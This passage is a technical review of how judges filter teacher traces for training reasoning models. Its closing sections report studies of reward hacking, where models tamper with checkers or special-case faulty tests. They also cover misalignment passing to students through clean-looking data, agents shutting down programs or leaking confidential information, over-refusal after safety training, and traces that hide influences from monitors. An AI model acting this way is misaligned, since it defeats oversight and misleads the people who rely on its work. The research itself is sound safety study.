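Scoring the student with the same judge that filtered its training data is circular. The filter keeps text that the judge rates highly, the student learns to imitate that text, and the judge then rates the student's output more highly. This would happen even if the judge's ratings had nothing to do with good reasoning. If a judge gave high ratings to every step that began with "Therefore", the filtered data would contain a larger share of such steps, the student would write more of them, and its score would rise. Accuracy avoids this problem when it is measured against an answer key.

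Do and colleagues used CaSE to grade solutions from the students in the sample-filtering experiment. A solution counts as coherent or relevant only if every step passes.

| Student | Coherent: s1K (%) | Coherent: filtered (%) | Relevant: s1K (%) | Relevant: filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.00 | 36.67 | 36.67 | 42.22 |
| 8B | 40.00 | 41.11 | 47.78 | 45.56 |
| 32B | 46.67 | 53.33 | 46.67 | 60.00 |

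Five of the six figures rose. Relevance fell for the 8-billion-parameter student even though its accuracy rose by 5.6 points, so judged quality and accuracy don't always rise together. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the judge rated every step relevant in 54 of 90 solutions, but only 33 of the 90 had the correct answer, so at least 21 of those 54 had wrong answers.

SLIM's figures need a further correction because most of the reported improvement comes from students writing fewer parts. In the outputs of students trained on OpenSourceR1-Hard, the number of parts that failed at least one criterion fell by 25.9%, from 14,234 to 10,554, but the total number of parts also fell by 21.7%. The share of parts that failed therefore fell by only about 5% in relative terms. If half of the parts had failed before, about 47% would fail afterwards. The same calculation for DeepMath-Hard gives a relative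 drop of about 6%.

Using a different judge for grading helps a little. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science code, similarly filtered its questions by having GPT-5.4 judge problem descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, because models tend to favour text from their own family. Two of the researchers also labelled 385 random examples from each filtering stage by hand.

A judge from another model family may still share the first judge's preferences. The two judges in *From Procedures to Permissions* agreed closely, which suggests that the filter doesn't depend on one model. It also means that the second judge would be a poor independent check on the trained student, since it would have chosen nearly the same data.

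A better check would be to use human graders who don't know which student wrote each solution and whose instructions differ from the judge's. People who apply SLIM's five criteria will reward short lists of finished attempts just as QwQ-32B does, whereas a mathematician asked only to find mistakes might not. Neither Do and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report a human comparison of their trained students' solutions.

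## Whether errors in the training traces harm the student

In experiments, students trained only on traces with wrong answers have often improved almost as much as students trained on correct ones. This casts doubt on the assumption behind filtering for correctness, that students learn the mistakes in their training data.

### Training only on wrong answers

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. The researchers picked 3,000 problems at random from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection of maths problems, and had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each with its long reasoning mode turned off. An answer-checking program sorted the 48,000 traces into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of four student models on one set or the other.

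They repeated the experiment with a second loss, which uses $-p$ in place of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. The gradients of the two losses differ by a factor of $1/p$:

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

When the student assigns a token probability $p=0.01$, the standard loss produces a gradient 100 times as large as the alternative does. In principle, the alternative could protect a student from mistakes to which it assigns low probability.

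The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with 16 tries at each problem.

| Student | Untrained (%) | Standard loss, correct / incorrect traces (%) | −p loss, correct / incorrect traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 / 25.9 | 30.7 / 30.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1 | 42.8 / 43.2 | 44.1 / 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 / 38.0 | 39.6 / 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 29.2 / 26.7 | 29.6 / 29.0 |

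Students trained on incorrect traces scored 0.9 points lower on average than students trained on correct ones, and the gap was about the same with either loss. They reached 97.7% of the correct-trace students' accuracy and 94.7% of those students' improvement over the untrained models.

The 0.9-point gap is small, but so are the gains from most filters. For example, deleting bad parts with SLIM added about one point. Training on correct traces gave better results in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests that wrong answers do some harm, although all eight comparisons use the same two training sets.

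The design may also understate that harm. The incorrect set is 16% larger, so students trained on it for the same three epochs got more updates. It also contains more traces from hard problems, because problems the teacher always solves add no traces to it. If harder problems make better training data, as many developers believe, they could partly make up for the errors.

The result holds outside mathematics. On a general knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), GPQA Diamond and a coding benchmark, students trained on correct traces and students trained on incorrect ones differed by about one point on average, and those trained on incorrect traces sometimes did better. Yu and colleagues also trained two students on science questions. The larger one averaged 38.5% on three non-maths benchmarks after training on incorrect traces and 37.6% after training on correct ones.

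With a different teacher, Gemma3-12B, the maths gap between students trained on correct and incorrect traces was at most 0.6 points. The gap was wider for one student when Qwen3-4B wrote the traces in long reasoning mode. That student, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with incorrect ones. Long traces are the ones developers most often want to filter, so this comparison is worth repeating with more students.

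These experiments show that the rejected half of the data is nearly as useful as the accepted half. They don't directly test outcome filtering, because no student in the main comparison trained on all 48,000 traces, so it remains unclear whether using both halves would be better.

### A comparison with human solutions

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had concluded ten months earlier, in *Shape of Thought*, that model-written traces with wrong answers can teach a student more than correct solutions written by people. Their main teacher was Gemma-2-27B. They tested students on competition maths (MATH500), grade-school maths (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42.

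| Test | Student | Human solutions (%) | Incorrect traces (%) | Correct traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |

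Each figure is the highest test score that the student reached at any point in training, so all of them are probably somewhat inflated.

The comparison with human solutions varies who wrote the text as well as whether it is correct. The human solutions were harder for the students to predict, and training on them worked better after the teacher had paraphrased them. Paraphrasing raised Gemma-2-9B's MATH500 score from 30% to 37%, above its score with the teacher's own correct traces. Incorrect traces may therefore work better than human solutions because their style suits the student, which measures of fit are meant to capture.

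For filtering, the relevant comparison is between correct and incorrect traces from the same teacher. On MATH500, Gemma-2-2B averaged 22.3% when Chandra and colleagues trained it on correct traces and 18.3% when they trained it on incorrect ones, across five random seeds. The standard deviations were below one point, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. On Countdown, training on correct traces gave scores 17 to 20 points higher. A failed Countdown trace never shows a successful search, even if all its arithmetic is right. On GSM8K, incorrect traces gave slightly higher scores, but each training set had only 594 samples.

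Chandra and colleagues then introduced much worse errors by asking the teacher for solutions in which every step used invented formulas and bad reasoning. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons.

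They mixed these solutions with correct traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result.

| Flawed share of the training set | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

Training on only flawed solutions made the student worse than it was before training, when it scored 12% without worked examples in its prompt. Poor fit can't explain the drop, because the student's initial loss was almost the same on the flawed solutions (0.59) as on the correct ones (0.57), and well below its loss on human solutions (0.86). This is the clearest evidence that wrong reasoning in training data can harm a student. However, the errors were far worse than those in ordinary failed traces. Training on ordinary failed traces gave 19%, about the same as training on the mixture with one-quarter flawed solutions.

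### Adding wrong traces to correct ones

In practice, a developer who has both kinds of trace wants to know whether to train on the correct ones alone or on everything.

Yu and colleagues found that incorrect traces helped when correct ones were scarce. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 15 epochs on 512 correct traces, then added up to five incorrect traces for each correct one. Average maths accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.4%, close to the 26.5% the same model reached with all 22,222 correct traces in the main experiment. The benefit shrank as they increased the number of correct traces, up to 5,120.

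The mixed set had six times as many samples and therefore six times as many updates. The student may have gained from the extra training, from the new problems, or from a more varied set in which each correct trace was a smaller part. A developer with only 512 correct traces may not care which, because the realistic alternative is to discard the incorrect ones.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in November while studying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems itself and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning often improves reasoning on unfamiliar subjects more than fine-tuning on fixed traces does. Hou and colleagues suspected that part of the advantage comes from the amount of data, since reinforcement learning used eight attempts (rollouts) at each problem, while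 their basic fine-tuning set kept one correct attempt.

They therefore fine-tuned on more data. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the traces came from a copy of it already trained with reinforcement learning. One training set had 39,623 correct rollouts. A second set added 98,641 incorrect rollouts to these, so 71% of its traces had wrong answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average on 12 general reasoning benchmarks (%) |
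|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| One correct rollout per problem (14,512) | 38.7 |
| 39,623 correct and 98,641 incorrect rollouts | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 |

Training on only the 39,623 correct rollouts gave a result slightly below reinforcement learning. Most of the five-point gain in the table therefore comes from the additional correct rollouts, and the incorrect ones added a smaller improvement. Repetition alone didn't produce that smaller improvement, because three epochs on the correct rollouts used a similar amount of training and did worse. Hou and colleagues had no set with another 98,641 correct rollouts, so they can't say whether correct ones would have helped more.

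Better answer formatting may also explain some of the gain. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so random guessing should score about 10%, yet several fine-tuned students scored around 1%, probably because the grader couldn't parse their answers. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points by which reinforcement learning beat the student trained on one rollout per problem. If the incorrect rollouts taught the student to format its answers more consistently, its average score would rise even if its reasoning stayed the same.

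Another of their findings seems to conflict with this. General reasoning improved when Hou and colleagues left out the problems that the model never solved during reinforcement learning, and they suggest that training on such problems hurts. But if each of those problems supplied eight wrong rollouts, they made up about 60% of the incorrect data that later helped. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

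### What a failed trace can teach

The simplest explanation is that most of a failed trace is sound. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the student has to multiply 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The correct trace simplifies the terms to 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, cancels nearly everything, and gets 502. The incorrect trace uses the same method but starts and ends one term too late, which gives 503/2. A student trained on the incorrect trace can still learn how to handle this kind of product.

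An answer check can also keep a trace with a worse method than one it rejects. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, the problem is to count the possible four-course programs drawn from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin that include English and at least one maths course. The correct answer is nine. One trace counts the programs with both maths courses three times and gets the right total by coincidence, since 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another correctly separates the programs with both maths courses, only algebra and only geometry, but counts six options instead of three in each of the last two cases and gets 15. An outcome filter would keep the first trace and discard the second.

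Chandra and colleagues checked a very small sample of 40 traces by hand, 20 with correct answers and 20 with incorrect ones. Thirteen of the traces with incorrect answers had only minor problems, while six of those with correct answers had faulty reasoning.

Yu and colleagues propose a broader explanation, which they call the behavioural hypothesis. On this view, the student benefits from training on long traces mainly by learning habits such as breaking a problem into parts, linking each step to the last and sustaining a long derivation. It then applies these habits to knowledge it already has. Individual facts in the traces matter less, so a few false ones do little damage.

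In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues compared the effects of changing the structure and the content of long traces. Their subtitle states the conclusion: "Structure, not content, is what matters!" If they are right, deleting a false step could do more damage than leaving it in, because the deletion breaks the trace's structure.

Yu and colleagues tested the behavioural hypothesis in two ways. They first gave students the training problems again. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of them before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces alone, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. If the student had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. However, this result may depend on the wrong answers varying, as the random errors did in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

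In the other test, they trained two larger models only on problems that each model could already solve at least seven times out of eight. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B and 643 for Qwen3-14B, with many traces per problem. Both models improved about as much as they did with traces for 3,000 random problems. The models can't have gained much from learning the answers, since they mostly knew them already.

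Both tests suggest that the students learned something more general than answers, but neither shows what. The gain could come from better planning or more careful calculation. It could also come partly from learning when to stop and how to write the answer, especially since most of the students were base models with little training in giving complete solutions. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to localised mistakes by a competent teacher, and tested no student larger than 14 billion parameters.

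Hou and colleagues give a different reason for wanting more traces: rare solution methods appear only in large sets. A student they trained only on traces that used common methods used rare methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 108 for a student trained without this restriction. Incorrect rollouts may add more rare methods, but this experiment didn't test these rollouts separately.

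### Better answers with worse reasoning

All of these studies scored students by their answers, so we can't tell from them whether a student reasons soundly or just reaches the right answer more often. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, also checked the steps and found that the accuracy of the answers and the soundness of the steps can change in opposite directions.

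The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. An outcome filter had already removed solutions with wrong answers. They compared the student's reasoning on 1,273 test questions before and after training. They divided one trace per question into steps and had a judge, Kimi-K2.6, label each step correct, wrong or uncertain. They gave the judge only the question, the correct answer and a single step, so that a persuasive argument elsewhere in the trace couldn't influence it. They also prompted it to ignore tone and confidence.

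| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one attempt | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Correct answers, majority vote of 64 attempts | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Wrong steps, all questions | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Wrong steps, where both answers were correct | 22.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Wrong steps, judge not shown the correct answer | 28.8 | 46.2 | – |
| Wrong steps, according to a clinical expert | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

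These error rates exclude steps that the judge called uncertain. The trained student wrote fewer steps, and by the judge's count the average trace went from 2.4 wrong steps and 5.6 correct ones to 3.2 of each. The error rate rose less when the traces were divided into sentences or blocks of equal length, but still by more than 13 points.

The error rates depend heavily on the judge. On 500 of the questions, GLM-4-32B labelled only 9.7% of the original student's steps wrong and 17.3% of the trained student's, and it gave no verdict on most steps. But every judge labelled a larger share of the trained student's steps wrong, and so did the expert, who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

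The largest rise was in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, where the error rate went from 31.1% to 61.8%. This figure is less reliable than the others because a judge given the correct diagnosis may mark down a sensible alternative that a doctor would want to consider. When the judge worked without the diagnosis, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and Jiang and colleagues don't base their main claim on it.

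Answers could improve because choosing among four options doesn't require every medical claim to be true. In the majority vote, training turned 159 wrong answers into correct ones. For 123 of these questions, the correct option was already the untrained student's second most common choice, so training only had to move some votes to it.

Other common measures did not reveal a problem either. The student's confidence predicted whether its answer was right better than before, and it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often. A developer who looked only at accuracy and confidence would have seen only improvement.

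The audit doesn't show that errors in the training data caused the decline. The teacher's traces had a smaller share of wrong steps than the student's own traces had before training, so the student wasn't simply copying mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each detail right. Two results fit this explanation. The share of wrong steps rose less, to 41.1%, when the teacher was weaker, and it also rose less in larger students. But the share fell from 56.5% to 49.1% in Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, perhaps because it still had basic medical knowledge to learn.

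A judge that removed the remaining errors from the teacher's traces might therefore help the student little. It would be more useful if the developer later used the trained student as a teacher, because an outcome filter would keep the student's traces that reached correct answers, and more than a third of the judged steps in those traces were wrong.

### Why the findings differ

A wrong answer often means that a trace contains one or two bad steps among many good ones, so removing wrong-answer traces changes the share of bad steps only slightly. The share matters more when nearly every step is bad, as in the invented solutions. In Chandra and colleagues' mixtures, accuracy fell by 15 points as the flawed share rose from zero to 100%, or by 0.15 points for each percentage point. If ordinary bad steps did equal harm, a step filter that reduced their share from 10% to 5% would add roughly 0.75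 points. Ordinary slips are probably less harmful than invented formulas, but the estimate is close to SLIM's gain, which suggests that developers should expect small improvements at most.

The harm probably also depends on the subject. In maths, a student can often derive the correct step from what it has already learned, so isolated errors in its training data may do less harm. A false claim about a drug or a disease is harder to detect by reasoning. For software agents, a mistake can affect many later actions, and adding failed runs to successful ones lowered the student's score in Slinko and colleagues' study. These explanations are plausible, but no study has trained students in all three fields with the same proportion of errors.

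Jiang and colleagues repeated their audit outside medicine. Training on grade-school maths barely changed Qwen3-8B's answer accuracy (92.4% to 92.6%) but raised its share of wrong steps from 6.7% to 11.3%. The teacher got 8.8% of its steps wrong, slightly more than the untrained student, so this doesn't cleanly replicate the medical result. On school science questions, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the share of wrong steps hardly changed. Answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy seem to diverge most where a correct answer leaves many claims unchecked.

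The value of wrong traces also depends on how many correct ones the student already has. A student with only 512 correct traces benefits from almost any competent reasoning, whereas Slinko and colleagues' student already had 5,000 successful runs to learn from. Hou and colleagues' result is the exception, since incorrect rollouts still helped when added to nearly 40,000 correct ones. But they measured performance on unfamiliar subjects, where variety may matter more than accuracy within the training subject, and their traces came from a stronger model whose style was close to the student's.

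Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of experiment. Human experts could count the wrong steps in solutions from Yu and colleagues' students, which have nearly equal accuracy, without knowing which training set each student had used. If the students trained on incorrect traces made no more mistakes, the case for filtering maths data by correctness would be much weaker. If they made more, training on incorrect traces would cause a problem that the 97.7% figure doesn't reflect, for anyone who reads the reasoning or reuses it as training data. The medical question needs a different test, with one student trained on the teacher's traces as written and another on the same traces with the wrong steps masked.

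## Unwanted behaviour that passes through a judge's filter

Unwanted behaviour is often more consistent across traces than ordinary mistakes are. A teacher model that gives unsafe advice, or cheats when it can't pass a test honestly, may do so in the same way across thousands of traces. Developers therefore use judges to remove unwanted behaviour as well as weak reasoning. The two jobs need different criteria, because a plan for stealing someone's banking details can be clear, accurate and well reasoned.

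A conduct filter also has less room for error than a maths filter, because students seem to pick up cheating more easily than ordinary errors. In *Countdown-Code*, a test environment, a model can either solve a maths problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer, which is called reward hacking. Students learned to do this when only 1% of their training traces contained it, and the behaviour returned in later reinforcement learning. If 10% of a teacher's traces contain cheating, and a judge removes nine in ten of those and nothing else, about 1.1% of the remaining traces still contain cheating.

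### A safety filter in practice

Models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 often comply with harmful requests. To correct this, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,961 distinct harmful requests in eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and crime, and wrote a safety policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1 then responded to each request, with the relevant policy included in its prompt.

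GPT-4o then scored each trace and answer out of 10 on three criteria: whether the text was helpful, honest and harmless throughout, whether it applied only the policy rules relevant to the request, and whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer. The researchers kept only the 2,368 samples (5.8%) that scored 10 on all three. They cut these to 1,000 to balance the categories and sources, then fine-tuned five student models on them. The table shows average scores on four safety benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks.

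| Student | Safe responses before / after (%) | Reasoning accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 / 90.3 | 44.2 / 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 / 93.3 | 60.4 / 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 / 94.6 | 56.3 / 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 / 95.6 | 70.2 / 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 / 96.1 | 74.8 / 76.1 |

Safety rose by 40 points on average, and reasoning accuracy fell by about one. A separate model, Llama Guard, graded the safety tests, so the filtering judge didn't also grade the students.

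Most of the gain doesn't depend on the strict threshold. Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained the two smallest students on 1,000 samples with middling scores, and these students gave safe responses 76.0% and 83.9% of the time. One student achieved about three-quarters of the full gain and the other about four-fifths. The main results include no student trained on 1,000 random samples from the same pool, so the filter's advantage over no filter is uncertain.

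When the researchers removed the reasoning traces and trained on the answers alone, safety was 18.5 points lower on average across three students, and 36.2 points lower for the smallest. Students evidently learn much of their behaviour from the reasoning as well as the answers, probably including unwanted behaviour.

The filter also couldn't check how the teacher handled harmless requests, because every request in the pool was harmful. Two of the trained students refused about 31% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Adding harmless requests of this kind to the training set reduced this to about 22%, but the share of safe responses on the safety benchmarks also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

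### Traits in traces that look clean

A judge can remove only what it can detect. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a trait can reach the student through data that show no sign of it. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a trait by fine-tuning it or by instructing it in a system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. The teacher then wrote number sequences, code or chains of thought about unrelated tasks. Cloud and colleagues removed anything that referred to the trait, even subtly, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. A control student trained on data from the same model without the trait.

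One of the traits was misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful or hostile answers. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that students trained on a misaligned teacher's chains of thought became misaligned too.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar chain-of-thought experiment on open-weight models, with a harmless trait. They prompted each teacher model to love a particular animal and had it solve GSM8K problems. They dropped traces that had wrong answers, mentioned the animal or were badly formatted, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. To measure the trait, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways and calculated the probability that its reply began with the teacher's animal.

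| Model | Change after control traces (points) | Change after animal-lover's traces (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.12 | +1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.75 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.03 | +0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.04 | +13.32 |

These are averages over several animals and the whole of training. The effect is large only in Gemma, and for two of the Qwen models the uncertainty is larger than the effect. But Gemma's result is hard to dismiss, because a student trained on correct maths solutions that didn't mention the animal became much more likely to name it.

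Askin and colleagues tested a more worrying trait, misalignment, with a model judge as the filter. They misaligned copies of Llama-3.1-8B by training them on narrow sets of bad advice or bad critiques, then had these teachers respond to ordinary prompts on many topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed misaligned responses, using a stricter threshold than it later used to grade the students. Students trained on the remaining responses still gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, up from 6.7% before training and compared with 83.3% for the teachers. Some of the remaining responses may have contained poor advice that was just good enough to pass. Maths solutions leave less room for bad advice, but students trained on the same teachers' solutions to competition problems still gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time.

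### Why a shared base model matters

An idealised case shows how unrelated text could carry a trait. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the student's starting point and $\delta$ is the small change that produced the trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. One small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

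$$\Delta\theta=\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at worst perpendicular to that direction, whatever the text is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student built on another base model, which has different weights and a different $J$. It also does not directly cover real training, which takes many steps on sampled tokens, or a prompted teacher, whose weights have not changed.

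*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait in prompted teachers to a single direction in the model's internal activations. Cancelling that direction while the teacher wrote its data removed nearly all of the transfer. Adding the direction to a model with no special prompt produced data that passed on the trait.

The effect is real but depends on the training method, the prompt and the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a student picked up animal preferences from number sequences when training updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA), but not when it updated all the weights. At one LoRA setting, a Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost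 no effect in a third model family, Ministral. These limits come from tests with number sequences or chess moves, so they may not apply to reasoning traces.

A teacher and student may not always need to share a base model. Draganov and colleagues (2026) had a prompted teacher write ordinary instruction data, and its attitudes passed to students from other model families even after they paraphrased the whole dataset. Such text can carry a trait in what it visibly emphasises and includes, which any model can learn.

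### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

In the most relevant case for filtering, an outcome filter works almost perfectly and the student still gets worse. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini short coding problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. A model can pass the wrong test only by adding a special case that returns the wrong output. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it added one in 28% of its solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem and used a judge to keep only honest ones. They also searched the results by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, which left 146 samples.

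They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples after removing the instruction to cheat from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before fine-tuning. Another copy, trained on the same samples with the instruction still in the prompts, hacked less often than before. The code was equally honest in both cases, so the difference came from the missing instruction.

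The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, the function has to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test, then writes the correct function. The instruction mattered because, when it is absent from the prompt, the student learns to have such thoughts unprompted rather than in response to the instruction.

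STAR-1 uses the same method for a good purpose. DeepSeek-R1 generated the responses with a safety policy in its prompt, but the training samples omit the policy, so the student learns to reason about safety rules without being given any.

Azarbal and colleagues repeated the training with other OpenAI models. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. All three hacked more than copies trained with the instruction in place. The visible reasoning probably accounts for part of the effect, since a purely hidden signal should depend on a shared base model. The evidence comes from one small coding dataset and a multiple-choice version of it.

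### Which filter could have caught it

No outcome filter could have caught this, because every final answer was acceptable. A sample filter applied to the reasoning could have dropped about 47 of the 146 traces (32%), those that stated an intention to pass the tests. The judge would need careful criteria, because a crude search for mentions of tests would also remove traces that identify a faulty test and solve the problem properly, which are what a developer wants.

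Step filters seem better suited to the suspicious passages, since the correct code rarely depends on them. A causal judge might also do well here, because it wouldn't see the honest code at the end and so couldn't use it to excuse an earlier plan to satisfy a faulty test. Unlike deletion, step masking would keep that plan in the student's context and train the student on the decision to reject it.

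Filtering by step or by whole sample would not help if the unwanted tendency is also present in steps that look innocent. Of ten random traces Azarbal read, seven seemed innocent, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline. Discussing the results, Azarbal predicted that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. The researchers reported no experiment that checked this prediction, and none with the reasoning removed.

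### Deleting the harmful steps

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested deleting steps from harmful agent runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 runs in which an agent met an obstacle and removed it improperly, for example by shutting down another program. Gemini then deleted the harmful steps and any comments about them. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on the original runs, the filtered runs, and several comparison sets, then placed each resulting model in a simulated situation where it could leak confidential information.

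| Training runs | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Public tool-use data | 7.3 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Harmful, with the harmful steps deleted | 24.6 |
| Harmful, with nothing deleted | 24.9 |

Deletion made almost no difference. About half of the rise from 4.6% also appeared with Gemini's harmless runs, so much of it is unrelated to the harmful instructions. The other half remained after a broad filter that also removed permission checks and checks for available resources.

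Dixit suggests that the tendency is spread through the order and choice of the remaining actions. Alternatively, the filter may have left evidence outside the steps, because it kept each run's original system message, which would still have listed the tools used in the deleted steps. The result comes from a single test prompt, run 1,000 times per model, and other tests for scheming detected none in any of the students. The runs contained no chain of thought, so deleting suspicious reasoning could still work better than deleting harmful actions did here.

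Masking has worked in one case, where it was applied to individual tokens. Nief and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) eliminated subliminal learning by masking the tokens that a teacher with the trait and a student without it would predict differently. A judge that only reads the text couldn't pick out these tokens, because they look ordinary. A limited literature search found no study that masked whole steps to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading.

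Yanagisawa and colleagues avoid having to find the tokens by adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the original model's predictions. They hold the penalty constant for the first of three epochs, then reduce it steadily to zero. In the GSM8K experiment, this cut the average rise in the animal preference from 3.32 points to 0.85. The average gain in maths accuracy barely changed (23.0 points without the penalty, 22.2 with it), although Llama lost 7.3 points.

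### Whether approved traces are faithful

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A judge reads only the text, so it could favour traces that omit an influence over traces that mention it. If a developer dropped every trace that mentioned a wish to pass the tests, the remaining data might include traces where the same wish shaped the answer without being mentioned. A limited search found no direct test of whether training on judge-approved traces makes a student's reasoning more or less faithful.

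There is evidence that a filter can fail to detect how a trace was produced. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces from teachers that had seen the correct answer with traces from teachers that hadn't. Training on the first kind lowered MATH500 accuracy by 16.2 points relative to training on the second. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the known answer early and then justified it. An answer check passes these traces, though a judge with suitable criteria might detect the pattern.

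The nearest positive evidence concerns monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect an influence from the trace. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) put hints, extra facts or pressure to cheat into a model's prompts. In one of their three training methods, a copy of the model also received private instructions to describe how it used the added material. A judge removed traces that described this unclearly, didn't match their answers or revealed the private instructions. The original model then trained on the remaining traces without those instructions. All three methods generally improved monitorability, but this one combines the instructions with the judge, so the judge may have contributed little to the improvement. A trace can also help an observer detect an influence without faithfully explaining the answer.

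Even monitorability is hard to measure, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. If a hint raises the frequency of an answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, at least a share $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of those answers happened because of the hint. If the observer detects the hint's influence in a share $D$ of the hinted answers, its detection rate $r$ for the answers that the hint caused satisfies

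$$\max\left(0,\frac{D+R-1}{R}\right)\le r\le\min\left(1,\frac{D}{R}\right)$$

With $p_0=0.2$, $p_1=0.5$ and $D=0.6$, the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. After a Qwen model was trained with one of the other methods, its score on a logic task rose 12.45 points when Fu and colleagues calculated it from the upper limit and fell 6.22 points when they used the lower limit.
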